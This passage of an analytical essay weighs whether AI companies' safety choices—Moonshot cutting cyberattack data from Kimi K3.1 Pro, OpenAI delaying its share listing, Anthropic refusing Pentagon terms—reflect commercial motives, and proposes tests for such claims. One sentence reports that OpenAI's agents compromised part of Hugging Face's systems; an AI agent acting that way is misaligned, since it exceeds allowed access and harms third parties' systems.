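The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse before releasing the model in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

How much Moonshot gave up depends on the comparison. The model fails the test 19% of the time, twice the 9.5% it would have otherwise. But it still scores 81%, compared with its predecessor's 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the possible improvement, and a criminal would still find the new model far more useful than the old one.

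The commercial sacrifice may have been small. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a broad index of abilities in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Security companies may want a model that understands attacks, but we can't tell from a lower score on one test whether Moonshot lost any of them as customers.

Moonshot could also gain from the change. If someone used its model in a major attack, foreign governments might restrict it and foreign businesses might avoid it. A company that says it had to weaken its model also tells buyers that the model is strong.

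The choice also makes sense for safety. Moonshot loses control of an open-weight model once it is released, so what it leaves out of the training data matters more than it would for a company that controls access. Someone could retrain the model on the missing material, but that takes effort and skill. Moonshot's decision is evidence against the expectation that open-weight developers ignore misuse after release. Anthropic's refusal is much stronger evidence of willingness to accept a loss for the sake of safety.

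### OpenAI's delayed listing

Altman told Fortune on 11 September 2026 that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares that year. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he said (also quoted in Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He wanted to work on safety and alignment, and on cooperation between companies and governments, while OpenAI was still private.

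The decision to wait looks expensive, since a listing could have valued OpenAI at $1 trillion. Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but the company already had other reasons to wait. Ma notes that The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. A main consideration then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and quickly fallen. OpenAI's finance chief also mentioned a 2027 listing in August, and markets were still unsettled in September.

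Waiting also had advantages. A private company doesn't have to publish risk factors, and OpenAI would have had a lot to explain after its agents compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Berkowitz and Phifer observe that the announcement put pressure on Amodei, who called for slower AI development on the day Fortune released the interview, while his company prepared to go public.

Anthropic went ahead and raised $81.3 billion in November. Two companies whose leaders gave similar warnings on the same weekend therefore made opposite decisions about selling shares, which suggests that safety concerns didn't determine the decision at both.

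Delaying a share sale doesn't by itself make AI development slower or safer. Altman said OpenAI had discussed pausing at new levels of capability to give safety work time to catch up. A pause would cost the company revenue directly, so it would be much better evidence of concern than a later listing date.

### When a commercial explanation can't be wrong

A determined critic could find a commercial motive for all three decisions. The critic could say that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms to impress recruits, that Moonshot weakened its model to reassure foreign buyers, and that OpenAI waited for a better share price. Any of these explanations could be true, but if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, the critic could have found a commercial motive for that too, by saying that it wanted the money.

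If an explanation fits whatever a company does, no evidence could count against it. Even a costly refusal would not be evidence of a company's motives, because a company that cares only about money would be just as likely to refuse.

To avoid this, the critic has to name the benefit, say who provides it, and decide which result would prove the explanation wrong. Here are some possible tests.

| Decision | Suspected benefit | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
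|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its two limits | Easier recruitment | More people accept its job offers and mention the refusal | Recruitment doesn't improve compared with competitors |
| Anthropic keeps its two limits | Trust among business customers | New customers give the refusal as a reason | Anthropic loses more business from contractors than it gains elsewhere |
| Moonshot removes cyberattack material | Sales to foreign businesses | It promotes the removal mainly to them | It also removes the material from models it sells only in China |
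| OpenAI delays its listing | A higher share price | It lists when markets recover, with the safety work unfinished | It waits through a strong market to finish the work |

Reputation is the hardest benefit to test, because almost any admirable act improves it. A critic can also describe this year's loss as an investment that will pay off over the next decade. A fairer test would set a time limit beforehand, perhaps two years, and count any cost the company hasn't recovered by then as real.

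A company can act on principle and still profit, so a later benefit doesn't prove that the motive was commercial. A loss doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because executives can expect a profit and be wrong. Internal forecasts from before the decision would be better evidence than the results. The commercial explanation would look much stronger if Anthropic's leaders expected in February to gain more business than they lost, but it would be hard to defend if they expected a serious loss and refused anyway.

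Companies' own explanations should be tested the same way, because a company can give a good-sounding reason for any limit it keeps or drops. If OpenAI rewrote its usage policy for clarity, as it claims, we would expect it to keep refusing most of the military work it had refused before. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI among the companies that reversed their bans on military use, so that prediction seems to have failed.
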